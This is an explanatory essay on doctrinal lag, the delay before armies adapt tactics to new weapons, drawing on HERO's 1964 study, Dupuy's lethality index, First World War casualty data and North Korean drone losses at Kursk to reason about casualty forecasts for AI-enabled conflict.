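# Doctrinal lag after new military technologies and what it implies for AI casualty forecasts

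## What doctrinal lag is and what a casualty forecast has to predict

Doctrinal lag is the time between an army's adoption of a new weapon and when its tactics, organization and doctrine fit that weapon. An army can also lag as a target, when an enemy has a weapon it has not learned to survive. In the winter of 2024–25, about 11,000 North Korean soldiers fighting for Russia in its Kursk region crossed open ground in groups under Ukrainian drones. Within three months, some 4,000 of them were casualties, including about 1,000 dead, according to Western officials cited in the BBC's *About 1,000 North Koreans killed fighting Ukraine in Kursk, officials say*. Drones had been a familiar part of the fighting in eastern Ukraine for years, but they were new to the North Koreans.

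AI-enabled conflict is armed conflict in which AI helps to find targets, steer weapons, plan or command. Anyone forecasting deaths in such conflict faces the same difficulty, because they may know what a weapon can do without knowing how long armies will take to learn to use it and adapt to facing it. One hypothesis is that this delay drives deaths. A rival hypothesis is that deaths depend on whether the technology makes attacking easier than defending. Comparing the two requires careful definitions.

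### Doctrine, lag, adaptation and balance

The British Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Army doctrine primer (ADP)*, since withdrawn, defined doctrine as "a set of beliefs or principles held and taught". American usage is wider. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Army Doctrine*, drawing on an old US Army field manual, includes fundamental principles, tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols. Casualties depend on what soldiers actually do under fire, so doctrine here means the taught and practiced way in which a force organizes and fights. In Napoleon's day, for example, infantry stood shoulder to shoulder in lines two or three ranks deep, which suited their smoothbore muskets.

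Doctrinal lag is the time between the adoption of a weapon and its assimilation into an effective military system. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, distinguishes these two stages from the earlier invention of a workable prototype. According to the study, long-range rifles, breechloaders, machine guns and quick-firing artillery slowly made the close infantry line obsolete, but armies did not fully assimilate these weapons until the Germans introduced the combat team in 1918. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) quotes a passage in which Dupuy, the retired colonel who directed the organization, ranked assimilation well above invention or adoption in importance.

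Under the 1964 definition, one sign of assimilation is a drop in the user's own casualties. If historians use that drop to date the end of the lag, long lags will go with high casualties by definition, so the correlation will not show that lag predicts casualties. A fair test has to date the end of the lag from other evidence, such as training or the formations that troops used.

The starting point of the lag also needs to be defined carefully. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, describes the delay between a technology becoming available and doctrine adapting to it. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of the early laser-guided bomb, which worked in Vietnam well before American forces used it widely. She writes that AI has moved from research into combat in months, ahead of doctrine and training. Earlier adoption does not by itself shorten doctrinal lag. If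 trainers and doctrine writers catch up no sooner than they used to, the weapon is in combat for more of the lag.

Adaptation speed is how quickly a force changes its behavior after a new threat or opportunity appears. The North Korean troops at Kursk adapted quickly. Ukrainian troops first confirmed ground combat with them in December 2024, the Associated Press reported. At first they fought drones in groups of three, with one man as bait while the others shot, and the results were disastrous, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Military Intervention in Kursk* (2025). They withdrew in January to regroup and had returned by February 8, better adapted to drones, according to the Boston Globe's *Russia pushes Ukraine back with drones, N. Korean troops*. By then they had observation posts to warn of drones, and they advanced in groups of six. They also seem to have turned to shotguns when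 their jammers worked poorly, according to 38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* (2026).

All this took a couple of months, and it did not end the losses. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine reveals new figures for North Korean troop losses* (2026) gives South Korean and British estimates of about 6,000 killed and injured for the whole Kursk campaign, and a Ukrainian estimate of over 7,000 casualties. The Ukrainian soldiers in the Globe's report still saw the frontal assaults that had killed so many.

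An army can learn quickly and still lag behind, because its opponent is learning too. *Accelerating Adaptation on the Western Front and Today* (Lynch, 2021) treats the First World War in the west as a race to adapt. The Hindenburg Line, a German defensive system, was among the strongest positions in western Europe when it was built in 1916, but it was obsolete by the time Allied forces reached it in 1918.

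The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars measure it in several competing ways, and the simplest is to count who wins. *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) does this for 595 battles between 1600 and 1973. Attackers won 77 percent of the battles from the 1600s but only 49 percent of those from 1860 to 1899, although they outnumbered the defender in two-thirds of those later battles. The handbook attributes the fall to the conoidal bullet, a pointed projectile for rifled muskets that increased the infantryman's effective range from under 200 meters to over 1,000. Win rates are an imprecise measure because commanders mostly attack when they expect to succeed, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

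### Casualties, deaths and the days in between

In military usage, battle casualties include the killed, wounded, captured and missing, though news reports often use the word to mean only deaths. The "killed in action" count is lower than the number of dead, because a soldier who reaches medical care alive and later dies is still counted as wounded. Dupuy and colleagues find that weapons have wounded about four men for each one killed, and that roughly one in four of those hit eventually dies.

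The share of those hit who die depends on medicine and on the weapon. The handbook's American figures imply that about 30 percent of those hit in the Civil War died, compared with about 22 percent in Korea. Poison gas caused more than a third of American casualties in the First World War, but fewer than 2 percent of the gas casualties were killed in action.

Casualty counts are unreliable. Dupuy and colleagues warn that most reports overstate enemy losses and understate friendly ones. In mid-January 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine put the number of North Koreans killed and wounded at 4,000, while American estimates were near 1,200, the Associated Press reported. With estimates that far apart, nobody could have scored a forecast of the Kursk fighting to better than a factor of three at the time.

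Military casualty counts leave out some deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Kreps treats the case as a failure of preparation, in which operators under stress misread ambiguous signals. A forecast built on military casualties would miss all 290 deaths. Battle casualty figures also leave out disease, which was the largest single cause of losses in armies until the early twentieth century.

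Casualty figures also depend on the period they cover. *A slaughter, then oblivion, mark France's deadliest day in World War One* (Sage, 2014) puts the French dead of August 22, 1914 at 27,000. The war lasted more than four more years, and nothing about that day determined the final total. The handbook's figures for American ground forces show how much a daily rate and a total over a longer period can diverge.

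| War | Average daily casualty rate of a division in an engagement | Average annual casualty rate of the force in the theater |
|---|---|---|
| Civil War | 13% | 24% |
| First World War (1918) | 4% | 53% |
| Second World War | 1.2% | 18% |
| Korean War | 0.9% | 15% |

A division's casualty rate per day of battle in 1918 was less than a third of what it had been in the Civil War, but the annual casualty rate was more than twice as high. Civil War battles were short, with days or weeks of quiet between them, while in 1918 the fighting often went on day after day. Dividing the annual rate by the daily one gives the equivalent of about two days of battle a year in the Civil War and thirteen in 1918. This arithmetic is crude, since the annual rate also covers troops who were nowhere near the fighting, but it shows that the higher annual rate came from more days of battle.

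Casualty rates also depend on the size of the unit. In the Second World War, an American company in an engagement lost an estimated 21 percent a day and a division about 1 percent, because many people in a division are not fighting at any given moment. A forecast that applied a company's rate to an army would be far too high.

### Deaths as a product of four terms

One can write the battle deaths in a war as a product:

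**deaths = people exposed × daily casualty rate × days of fighting × share of casualties who die**

This is true by definition for any war, provided the terms match. If "people exposed" means every soldier in the theater, the rate has to be the theater's rate and the days have to be calendar days. For a division in battle, the calculation has to use the battle rate and the number of days in battle. Civilian casualties need a separate calculation with their own exposure and rate.

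Kursk shows why a daily casualty rate has to be matched to the period it covers. The North Koreans had 4,000 casualties among 11,000 soldiers, or about 0.4 percent a day over the roughly 90 days after they arrived. Ground combat had lasted only about 45 days, and over that period the rate was about 0.8 percent a day. With a quarter of the casualties dying, either rate gives about 1,000 deaths over its own period. Even the higher rate is below the 1.2 percent for an American division in an engagement in the Second World War. The published figures do not show whether most of the 11,000 were fighting. If they were, their daily losses were not unusual by historical standards, and the total was high because those losses continued for weeks.

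A forecast made before a war has one more term, the chance that the war happens:

**expected deaths = probability of war × average deaths if it happens**

Suppose that 100,000 soldiers are exposed, that replacements keep the number constant, and that 0.1 percent become casualties each day. That is 100 casualties a day, or 20,000 over 200 days of fighting. If a quarter of them die, the war kills 5,000 soldiers. With a 10 percent chance of war, expected deaths are 500. The table compares this invented case with two variations. In one, the armies take 50 days to learn how to face a new weapon. In the other, a strong defense makes war less intense, much longer and less likely.

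| Case | Daily casualty rate | Days | Deaths if war comes | Probability of war | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 200 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Slow learning | 0.2% for 50 days, then 0.1% | 200 | 6,250 | 10% | 625 |
| Strong defense | 0.05% | 800 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

In the last row, the daily rate is half the baseline, the war kills twice as many people, and expected deaths are unchanged. Depending on which column they chose, someone could argue that the strong defense had made war less deadly, more deadly or no different. Real forecasts are further complicated because the terms tend to move together. If big wars also tend to be long, multiplying the average size by the average length gives too low a number.

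### Where the two predictors part

A lag most directly affects the daily casualty rate. Troops who bunch together offer a new weapon more targets, and Dupuy and colleagues find that casualty rates doubled when the conoidal bullet arrived. The rates later resumed a long decline, mainly because armies spread their soldiers over more ground. But learning can also raise the rate. Around 1795 winners lost about 9 percent a day in battle and losers 16 percent; by about 1812 the figures were 15 and 20. The handbook gives two reasons. Napoleon's enemies had begun to learn his methods, which made both sides more efficient at killing, and his own troops had declined in quality. So an army that adapts quickly saves its own soldiers but may well inflict more casualties on the enemy, and total casualties could rise or fall.

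The lag can also make a war longer and larger. Lynch writes that tactics in 1914 had barely changed since the previous century, and that by November neither side knew a tactic that could produce a decisive victory. The armies turned to mass, which put more people within range of enemy fire for longer.

The offense-defense balance, like doctrinal lag, may affect the casualty rate and the length of a war, but it may also affect the probability of war, which lag hardly changes. A familiar argument holds that governments start wars more readily when attacking looks easy, whether or not it is. Most of the young men who marched in 1914 expected a short war decided by the offensive. If their governments shared that belief, it could have made war more likely even though it was false. The true balance then shaped the fighting. Neither the balance nor the lag helps much in predicting the share of casualties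 who die, which depends more on wounds and medical care.

Both can explain the same stalemate. The weapons of 1914 may have favored the defender, or the attackers may not yet have learned how to attack with them. If the balance was responsible, losses should have stayed high until the weapons changed, whereas if the lag was responsible, they should have fallen as tactics improved, even with much the same weapons. In the first year of the war, the French, German and British annual casualty rates were at least one and a half times their averages for the whole war. That looks like learning, but the handbook's explanation for high early losses in general is that both sides later become exhausted as well as more careful, and exhaustion can lower losses without any improvement in tactics.

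A forecaster of AI-enabled conflict who relies on the offense-defense balance would ask whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and would expect the answer to affect how often wars start and how long they last. One who relies on adaptation speed would track how fast forces retrain and reorganize, and would expect the highest daily losses early in a war, among the troops who had learned least. Which approach would better predict the number of dead, and does the answer differ between a single day and a whole war?

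## How armies absorb a new weapon, and how long it takes

In a 1964 study, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) tried to measure how long armies take to adapt to new weapons. Trevor Dupuy's team of soldiers and historians chose 18 advances in weaponry, from the long Macedonian pike of the fourth century BC to the atomic bomb. For each advance, the team tried to establish when armies adopted it and when they learned to use it well.

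### How long the delays last

HERO estimated that armies took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon after a workable prototype existed, and that the doctrinal lag after adoption lasted about 20 more. Together, the two periods are about as long as an officer's career. HERO also found that doctrinal lag had hardly changed in a century, even though inventors were producing new weapons faster and faster.

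The tank fits these figures well. Armies first used it in battle in 1916, and HERO considered it fully assimilated in the German armored divisions of 1939–40. The long-range rifle fits them badly, since armies adopted it in the 1850s but, in HERO's judgment, did not fully assimilate it until 1918.

One reason may be that armies had few wars to learn from. HERO expected a lag of about 20 years only where three preconditions held: imaginative and knowledgeable leaders, a state that coordinated its industry and science with its armed forces, and a chance to learn from combat. By HERO's account, Prussia had organized itself to meet the first two from about 1840. But the German army had no major European war to learn from between 1871 and 1914. If combat experience matters this much, measuring the lag in calendar years will mislead, because an army may learn less in forty years of peace than in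 a few months of fighting.

The figure for the time from invention to adoption is less reliable. HERO's summary puts it at 15 to 20 years, but its conclusions use the same figure for the time between a major war and the next wave of new weapons. Individual cases also vary widely. Patrick Ferguson, a British major, invented a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776, but it took the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria to make the muzzle-loader obsolete.

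A long wait before adoption can shorten the lag that follows. American artillery officers asked for a light howitzer during the First World War, but the US Army did not adopt the 105 mm howitzer until 1941. In the meantime, American gunners separately developed new methods of directing fire, which worked extremely well with the new gun. According to HERO, the howitzer needed no further refinement once it had proved itself in combat. Kreps describes the opposite pattern for AI, which is adopted within months while the doctrine is still to come.

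### When a weapon counts as assimilated

HERO admitted that the end of the process is hard to date. It is easy to see that an army has not assimilated a weapon, and almost as easy to find a later time when it has, but the moment of change is less clear. HERO proposed four criteria:

1. Troops use the weapon confidently, under a doctrine that coordinates it with other weapons.
2. They use it effectively and flexibly in attack, so that an army with better leaders or more resources can exploit those advantages.
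3. They can deal with countermeasures, including ones they did not foresee.
4. Their own casualties fall sharply, often while they inflict disproportionate losses on the enemy.

The fourth criterion ties long lags to high casualties by definition. Leaving it out only partly solves the problem, because HERO also treated heavy losses and tactical stalemate as signs that an army had not assimilated a weapon.

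HERO's standard for assimilation requires success in attack. A machine-gun crew that stopped an assault in 1915 was using its weapon very effectively, but by that standard its army had still not assimilated the machine gun, because it did not yet know how to attack with it. Any technology that strongly favors the defender would therefore produce a long lag by definition, and the lag would partly measure the offense-defense balance, which is supposed to be the rival predictor.

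How well an army coordinates a new weapon with its other weapons and handles countermeasures is a safer guide to whether it has absorbed the weapon than casualty counts are. For example, historians can date the change in drill for the arquebus, the first handgun that armies used on a large scale, without counting the dead. At first soldiers fired it in massed volleys and were defenseless while they reloaded. Later they formed files ten deep, in which the front man fired and walked to the back to reload while the next man stepped up.

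HERO's own casualty figures only partly fit its theory. It classed the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War as wars in which tactics suited the weapons, and the American Civil War and the First World War as wars in which they did not. Yet even the winners of Napoleonic battles lost a slightly larger share of their men than Civil War armies, which lost an average of 14 percent killed and wounded in a battle. HERO also calculated that the most heavily engaged American units lost about 20.5 percent a day on their worst days in October 1918 and about 18 percent a day on their worst days in Normandy in 1944. Average daily casualty rates for whole divisions fit the theory better, falling by more than two-thirds from the First World War to the Second.

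### Why organizations are slow

Theodore Ropp, a historian at Duke University who wrote part of the study, said that new weapons change the conduct of war with "almost glacial slowness". He did not accept the usual civilian explanation that professional soldiers are simply conservative.

Some of the delay is financial. A major war leaves a state with debts and warehouses full of usable weapons, so its government wants the army to use up what it has. HERO suggested that the Allies helped the German army after 1918 by making it scrap its old equipment.

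Armies also get few chances to test their ideas, whereas a surgeon or an engineer finds out quickly whether a new method works. A French officer commissioned at 21 in 1872 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy, in 1914. He could have spent his whole career learning and teaching methods, and buying equipment, that nobody had tried in a war against a comparable army.

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) thought that new ideas often had to wait for the generation that fought the last war to retire, because those officers had made their careers with the old weapons and the ideas that went with them. It quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

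Armies can also have good reasons to be cautious. To change its tactics, an army has to retrain its men, rewrite its manuals and often break up units that work, and the new methods may still fail in battle. The change can also do political damage. Ropp noted that Frederick the Great saw that the new light infantry tactics might undermine the kind of discipline his army depended on. Ropp drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions to argue that people abandon an established method only when it has failed on a real problem and someone has a replacement ready. In 1914–16 the British army's methods failed against German trenches and machine guns, but the army had no replacement for them until junior officers and outsiders came up with the tank.

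Sometimes the information does not reach the people who write the manuals. Holley (2004), in *Technology and Military Doctrine*, recalls teaching aerial gunnery as a sergeant in early 1943 and learning from operational researchers that what he and his fellow instructors taught was wrong. Thirty-five years later he found army documents naming the organizations responsible for doctrine, but very little on how they should collect and analyze evidence. On this view, better reporting would shorten the lag even with the same generals in command.

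Ropp thought that small units may learn to counter a new weapon faster than their armies learn to exploit it. He was astonished by how flexibly small units dealt with machine guns, magazine rifles and quick-firing artillery, compared with how long armies took to develop the full use of those weapons in attack. A platoon under fire can dig in or spread out on its own initiative, but a new method of attack requires artillery, supply and command to change together. Armies may therefore learn to limit their own losses from a new weapon sooner than they learn to win with it.

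### Who breaks the inertia

Political scientists have disagreed about what makes an army change. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed forces rarely reform on their own, and that they change mainly after a defeat or when civilian leaders who fear one step in. One of his main cases is British air defense in the late 1930s, when ministers pushed the Royal Air Force toward fighters although its leaders preferred bombers.

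Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave officers more of the credit, including for British air defense, which air officers had worked on since the First World War. He argued that peacetime reform succeeds when respected senior officers create a path to promotion for younger ones who practice the new way of fighting. The US Navy did this for its aviators between the world wars. Reform then takes about a generation, because the younger officers need that long to rise.

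If Posen is right, the lag should shrink when a government feels threatened, whereas Rosen's theory predicts a peacetime lag of about a generation regardless of threat. HERO's steady 20-year lag seems to fit Rosen's theory better, though HERO dated assimilation largely by judgment and had few modern cases. The lag can be shorter in war. The German army reorganized its infantry attacks in 1917–18, within a few years of meeting the problem. But Rosen did not think wartime reform was easy, because an army may measure the wrong thing and so learn the wrong lesson from its own operations.

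Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much reorganization it requires. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing was cheap but required a different kind of organization, and well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it. Young organizations and those that experiment more should find such changes easier.

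If Horowitz is right, 20 years is an average over cases that have little in common, and so a poor forecast for any particular technology. A cheap weapon that fits existing units could spread in months, while one that requires new units and new careers could take decades. Two armies could also have very different lags with the same weapon. Posen and Rosen still help judge whether an army that needs to reorganize is likely to do it. The signs would be ministers worried enough to interfere and promotions among officers who specialize in the new weapon.

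### Measuring lethality

HERO found that armies assimilating a new weapon usually spread their soldiers out, which exposes fewer of them to each weapon and gives them more freedom to maneuver. To judge whether armies had spread out enough, HERO needed a measure of how deadly their weapons were. It had to devise its own scores because other organizations had documented theirs so poorly, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018).

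The army office that commissioned the study supplied a definition. Lethality is a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or make equipment ineffective in a given time. From this Dupuy built what he called a theoretical lethality index, which for most weapons is a simple product:

**index = shots per hour × targets per shot × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability**

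The range factor is 1 + √(range in yards ÷ 1,000). HERO assigned the mid-nineteenth-century rifle with the conoidal bullet 150 shots an hour, one target per shot, a 0.8 chance that a hit disables, an effective range of 600 yards, accuracy of 0.8 and reliability of 0.9. Its range factor is therefore 1 + √0.6, or about 1.775. Multiplying this by the other five figures gives about 153, which HERO recorded as 154. The score for a tank or aircraft is the combined score of its weapons multiplied by the square root of its speed, plus an allowance for the damage it can absorb.

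| Weapon | Theoretical lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| English longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus | 10 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Rifle with conoidal bullet | 154 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 |

The arquebus scores lower than the longbow, mostly because it was slow and unreliable. The French field gun scores far higher because of the number of targets per shot. HERO assumed one enemy soldier for every four square feet, so a shell that burst over 2,700 square feet would hit 675 men.

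HERO knew that no army stood like that under modern shellfire, but it wanted a common standard for weapons of all periods. The index therefore shows roughly what a weapon could do to troops who made no attempt to adapt, and real casualties fall far below it. By the index, a First World War machine gun was about 270 times as lethal as a flintlock musket. HERO estimated that on a day of intense combat each machine gun caused about 0.77 casualties and each musket 0.14, a difference of between five and six times. The magazine rifle scored about 17 times as high as the musket but in practice caused less than half as many casualties per weapon. These estimates are rough, since HERO assumed that rifles and machine guns had caused equal numbers of bullet wounds, but no plausible division of those wounds would close the gap between the index and actual casualties.

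### Lethality and area

HERO then compared forces of 100,000 men in four wars. For each force, it added up the indices of all the weapons, estimated the area the force occupied, and calculated how long reserves would take to cross it from corner to corner. The ratios in the fourth column follow from HERO's figures.

| War | Lethality index (millions) | Area (square miles) | Area ÷ index | Hours for reserves to cross |
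|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 1.46 | 2.95 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 0.60 | 8.5 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 1.35 | 3.9 |

The area was nearly one and a half times the index in millions in the two wars in which HERO thought tactics suited the weapons, and well below the index in the other two. The same number of men occupied only about a quarter more ground in the Civil War than in Napoleon's armies, although weapons had become 2.6 times as lethal. By the First World War, they occupied nearly 14 times as much ground as in the Civil War, but lethality had risen 16-fold.

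HERO drew two rules from these comparisons. A force should occupy at least one square mile for every million points of its lethality index. It should also stay compact enough for its reserves to reach any part of the area within about four hours.

A corps of 100,000 men in 1918 had an index of 232.8 million, so by the first rule it needed at least 233 square miles. It had 140. If its commander had spread it over 233 square miles in the same shape, the longest distance across would have grown from 17 miles to about 22, and reserves walking at two miles an hour would have needed 11 hours to cover it. In four hours they could walk eight miles, and a rectangle that measures eight miles from corner to corner holds at most 32 square miles.

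So by HERO's rules, no arrangement of that corps could have worked on foot. A Civil War army could have managed it, because if it had spread over 14.3 square miles and kept its usual shape, about four times as wide as it was deep, its reserves could have crossed in just under four hours. The Civil War shortfall therefore looks like a true doctrinal lag, which generals could have corrected with the means they had. In 1914–18 part of the problem was transport, and it eased when troops moved by truck instead of on foot. German infantry broke through in 1918 with new tactics and without that mobility, but their supplies could not keep up, which suggests that doctrine could solve only part of the problem.

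### Why casualty rates fell

The same table helps explain why daily casualty rates fell while weapons became deadlier. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the lethality of a force of 100,000 rose about 233-fold and the area it occupied rose about 215-fold. A shell hits fewer men when they stand farther apart. If casualties were proportional to lethality and to the number of men per square mile, the casualty rate would have risen by only about 8 percent.

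In a day of battle, an American division in the Second World War lost less than a tenth of the share of its soldiers that Napoleonic armies had lost. Wider spacing between soldiers can explain why the daily loss rate didn't rise catastrophically, but not why it fell so far. Lawrence, in *Dispersion versus Lethality*, notes that soldiers also fought at longer distances and made more use of cover and concealment. In his view, changes in deployment and defense outweighed the improvement in weapons. Longer battles also lowered the daily rate, though not necessarily the total losses in a battle.

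An army can make some of these adjustments faster than others. Troops can use cover or leave wider gaps as soon as they understand the danger. Fighting in small, scattered groups takes longer to learn, even when an army knows it should spread out, because soldiers their officers can no longer see or shout to have to act on their own judgment. HERO concluded that this demanded better training, discipline and motivation, and more initiative at lower levels.

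### How far to trust the numbers

HERO had good reason to call its calculations "relatively crude and tentative". It used only four wars, and had classed them as good or bad fits before it calculated anything. Any dividing line between 0.72 and 1.35 would separate the two groups as well as the one it chose, so the rule describes those four wars but has not been shown to hold for any other.

The First World War result also depends heavily on how closely the men in the imaginary crowd stand. By HERO's figures, artillery supplies about 140 million of the 232.8 million points in the corps's index. If each man stood on 16 square feet instead of four, every shell would hit a quarter as many men, and the index would drop to about 128 million. The corps's 140 square miles would then have been enough. The Civil War finding does not have this weakness, because most of that army's points come from rifles,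 which hit one man at a time.

Some of the battlefield estimates are inconsistent. In the text of the annex, the Civil War rifle is 1.84 times as lethal in an average battle as the Napoleonic musket, but a summary table in the same annex lists slightly fewer casualties per weapon for the rifle (0.131) than for the musket (0.139). HERO had assumed, on evidence it admitted was scanty, that swords, bayonets and lances caused 30 percent of Napoleonic wounds, and had estimated battlefield areas roughly from maps.

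Weak data were a common problem in combat modeling. *Models, Data, and War*, a RAND critique from 1975, found that combat models seemed built to accommodate inadequate data, much of it of unknown relevance. A 1980 GAO report to the US Congress, also titled *Models, Data, and War*, warned that quantitative methods can rest on scientific fact or on "quantified judgment", and that decision-makers need to know which. Dupuy's index is largely quantified judgment. For instance, he chose the constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively".

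The broad trend is better supported than the index. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) analyzed a database of 660 battles fought between 1600 and 1982 and found that daily casualty rates fell as dispersion rose. The evidence on dispersion is thinner than the number of battles suggests, because the database records the depth of the armies' positions for only six wars.

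The timing is less settled. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of his view, Dupuy later wrote that daily casualty rates had been falling since 1600, with exceptions in the nineteenth century. The institute's later data partly contradict him. In *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017), daily losses are roughly level from the 1600s into the 1800s and only then decline, and the number of soldiers per kilometer of front stays about the same until the American Civil War. Dupuy's own studies also conflict on whether casualty rates rose with the conoidal bullet, a new weapon that should have caught armies unprepared. In the 1986 handbook by Dupuy and colleagues, casualty rates double when the bullet arrives, but HERO found in 1964 that average losses in Civil War and Napoleonic battles were almost identical.

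## Machine guns and artillery, 1914–1918

The casualty figures for the American Civil War may conflict because the rifled musket changed combat less than its range suggests. Paddy Griffith, a British historian, argued in *Battle Tactics of the Civil War* (1989) that infantry rarely used that range. Earl Hess, in *The Rifle Musket in Civil War Combat* (2008), put most firing at around 100 yards, much the same as with a smoothbore. Part of the reason is that the bullet flew slowly and in a high arc, so at long range it passed over everyone between the shooter and where it landed, and a soldier who misjudged the distance missed.

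If Griffith and Hess are right, few Civil War soldiers could hit anything at 500 yards, so generals who kept their men in close lines were not ignoring a danger at that range. HERO's case for a doctrinal lag in that war would also be weaker. With a range of 100 yards instead of 600, the rifle's score falls by about a quarter, and the ground a Civil War army occupied comes close to HERO's minimum. Attackers won fewer battles between 1860 and 1899, but that period also includes the later breechloaders and magazine rifles. By 1914, infantry did face deadly fire at long range.

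### How firepower stopped infantry in the open

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years studying the future of war, described the new rifles of the 1890s in *Is War Now Impossible?* He wrote that their bullets flew so flat, about five feet above the ground, that they could hit anyone standing in their path for 1,000 yards or more. A soldier no longer had to judge the distance exactly. He could fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and smokeless powder neither blocked his view nor gave away his position.

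Artillery had improved even more. An older gun's recoil threw the whole carriage backward, so the crew had to aim again after every shot. On a quick-firing gun, the barrel slid back and returned by itself, so the crew could keep firing at the same target. Shrapnel shells burst in the air and sprayed bullets over the men below. Bloch cited an estimate that 10,000 men advancing a mile and a half toward a single battery would face 1,450 shells scattering 275,000 bullets and fragments, or about 27 for each man.

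A machine gun gave a few men the firepower of dozens of riflemen. Crews often aimed it across the front instead of straight ahead, so that its bullets ran along a line of attackers and protected the next gun. Lynch describes German troops on the river Aisne digging trenches with interlocking fields of machine-gun fire by September 1914.

Barbed wire kept attackers under this fire longer. Men had to stop to cut through it, and they bunched up at any gap they found. Shelling often failed to cut the wire, and a long bombardment warned the defenders of an attack.

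Machine guns and artillery were more dangerous to attackers in combination. Lying down gave some protection from bullets but little from shells bursting overhead, and men who ran forward met barbed wire. Attackers who captured a trench had often lost contact with their own artillery, while the defender could bring up reserves by train.

The historian Antoine Prost, in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), writes that soldiers in August 1914 had no real knowledge of what heavy guns and machine guns did. They had been trained to win by infantry charges, so they ran across open fields toward the enemy's guns.

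### Which weapons caused the wounds

Medical records mostly point to artillery as the war's main killer, although popular memory gives that role to the machine gun. Prost attributes 60 percent of French wounds to shells, and 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Germany)* (2014) gives a slightly lower figure for the Germans. When attilio (2008) asked a history forum for such statistics in *casualties due to artillery*, one member quoted the British Official History. The American figures and those for the German dead come from Bellamy and Zajtchuk's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons*, a chapter of a military medical textbook. Their fragment figures include grenades.

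| Group | Artillery or fragments | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| French wounded | 60% | 34% |
| British wounded | 58.5% | 39% |
| German wounded | 54.7% | 39% |
| American wounded | 85% | 14% |
| German dead (sample) | 56% | 39% |

The German split is uncertain, because Bellamy and Zajtchuk also attribute 51 percent of wounds to bullets, which would put bullets ahead of artillery. A bigger problem is that hospitals recorded only the men who reached them alive, and bullets kill a larger share of those they hit. In German data from the Russian front in the Second World War, 30 percent of soldiers hit by bullets died on the battlefield, compared with 19 percent of those hit by artillery shells. If these rates had applied to the British in 1914–18, bullets would have killed slightly more men outright than shells, despite causing far fewer of the treated wounds. The direct evidence suggests the opposite,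 since fragments killed most of the Germans in the sample, but the sample's 14,486 cases are less than 1 percent of the German dead.

These statistics do not separate machine guns from rifles, which usually fired the same cartridges. If the two caused equal numbers of bullet wounds, as HERO assumed, machine guns accounted for about a fifth of British wounds. That share understates their importance, because a machine gun that forced a battalion to lie down could leave it exposed to artillery. The British army's supply of machine guns grew from a few hundred in 1914 to over 100,000 in 1918, according to the Western Front Association's *British Medical Casualties on the Western Front Part 2*.

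The share of wounds caused by bullets also varied with the kind of fighting. According to French figures in attilio's forum discussion, bullets caused only 6 percent of wounds at Verdun in August 1917, but 34 percent in Picardy in March 1918, when the armies were moving again. Movement cannot be the whole explanation, since the figure for 1914, which also saw mobile fighting, was only 23 percent.

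French surgeons were unprepared for the shell wounds of 1914. *L'évolution de la chirurgie des plaies de guerre des membres en 1914-1918* (Chauvin, Fischer and colleagues, 2002) recounts that surgeons had learned from earlier wars to expect fairly clean bullet wounds. In April 1914 Edmond Delorme, a leading authority, advised them to operate rarely near the front and to evacuate the wounded quickly. But shell fragments carried earth and clothing into the body, and gas gangrene returned. On September 28, less than two months into the war, Delorme reversed his advice for shell wounds. The equipment took longer. The first motorized surgical unit of the new kind entered service near the front only in May 1915. Doctrinal lag can therefore affect the share of casualties who die, though in this case the doctrine changed quickly.

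### Deaths month by month

The French army suffered its worst losses before trench warfare began. The French Ministry of Culture's *War on an industrial scale, death on an industrial scale* gives French army deaths for each year. The yearly German figures below are the differences between successive running totals in Robert Weldon Whalen's article on war losses in 1914-1918-online. They cover all fronts. The monthly rates are based on five months of war in 1914 and a little over ten in 1918.

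| Year | French dead | French dead per month | German dead | German dead per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 143,000 | 29,000 |
| 1915 | 330,000 | 27,500 | 486,000 | 40,000 |
| 1916 | 240,000 | 20,000 | 335,000 | 28,000 |
| 1917 | 150,000 | 12,500 | 308,000 | 26,000 |
| 1918 | 220,000 | 21,000 | 350,000 | 34,000 |

Prost's count in 1914-1918-online is even higher for the start of the war, at 310,000 French dead in four months, or about 77,500 a month. The ten-month battle of Verdun killed about 16,000 French soldiers a month.

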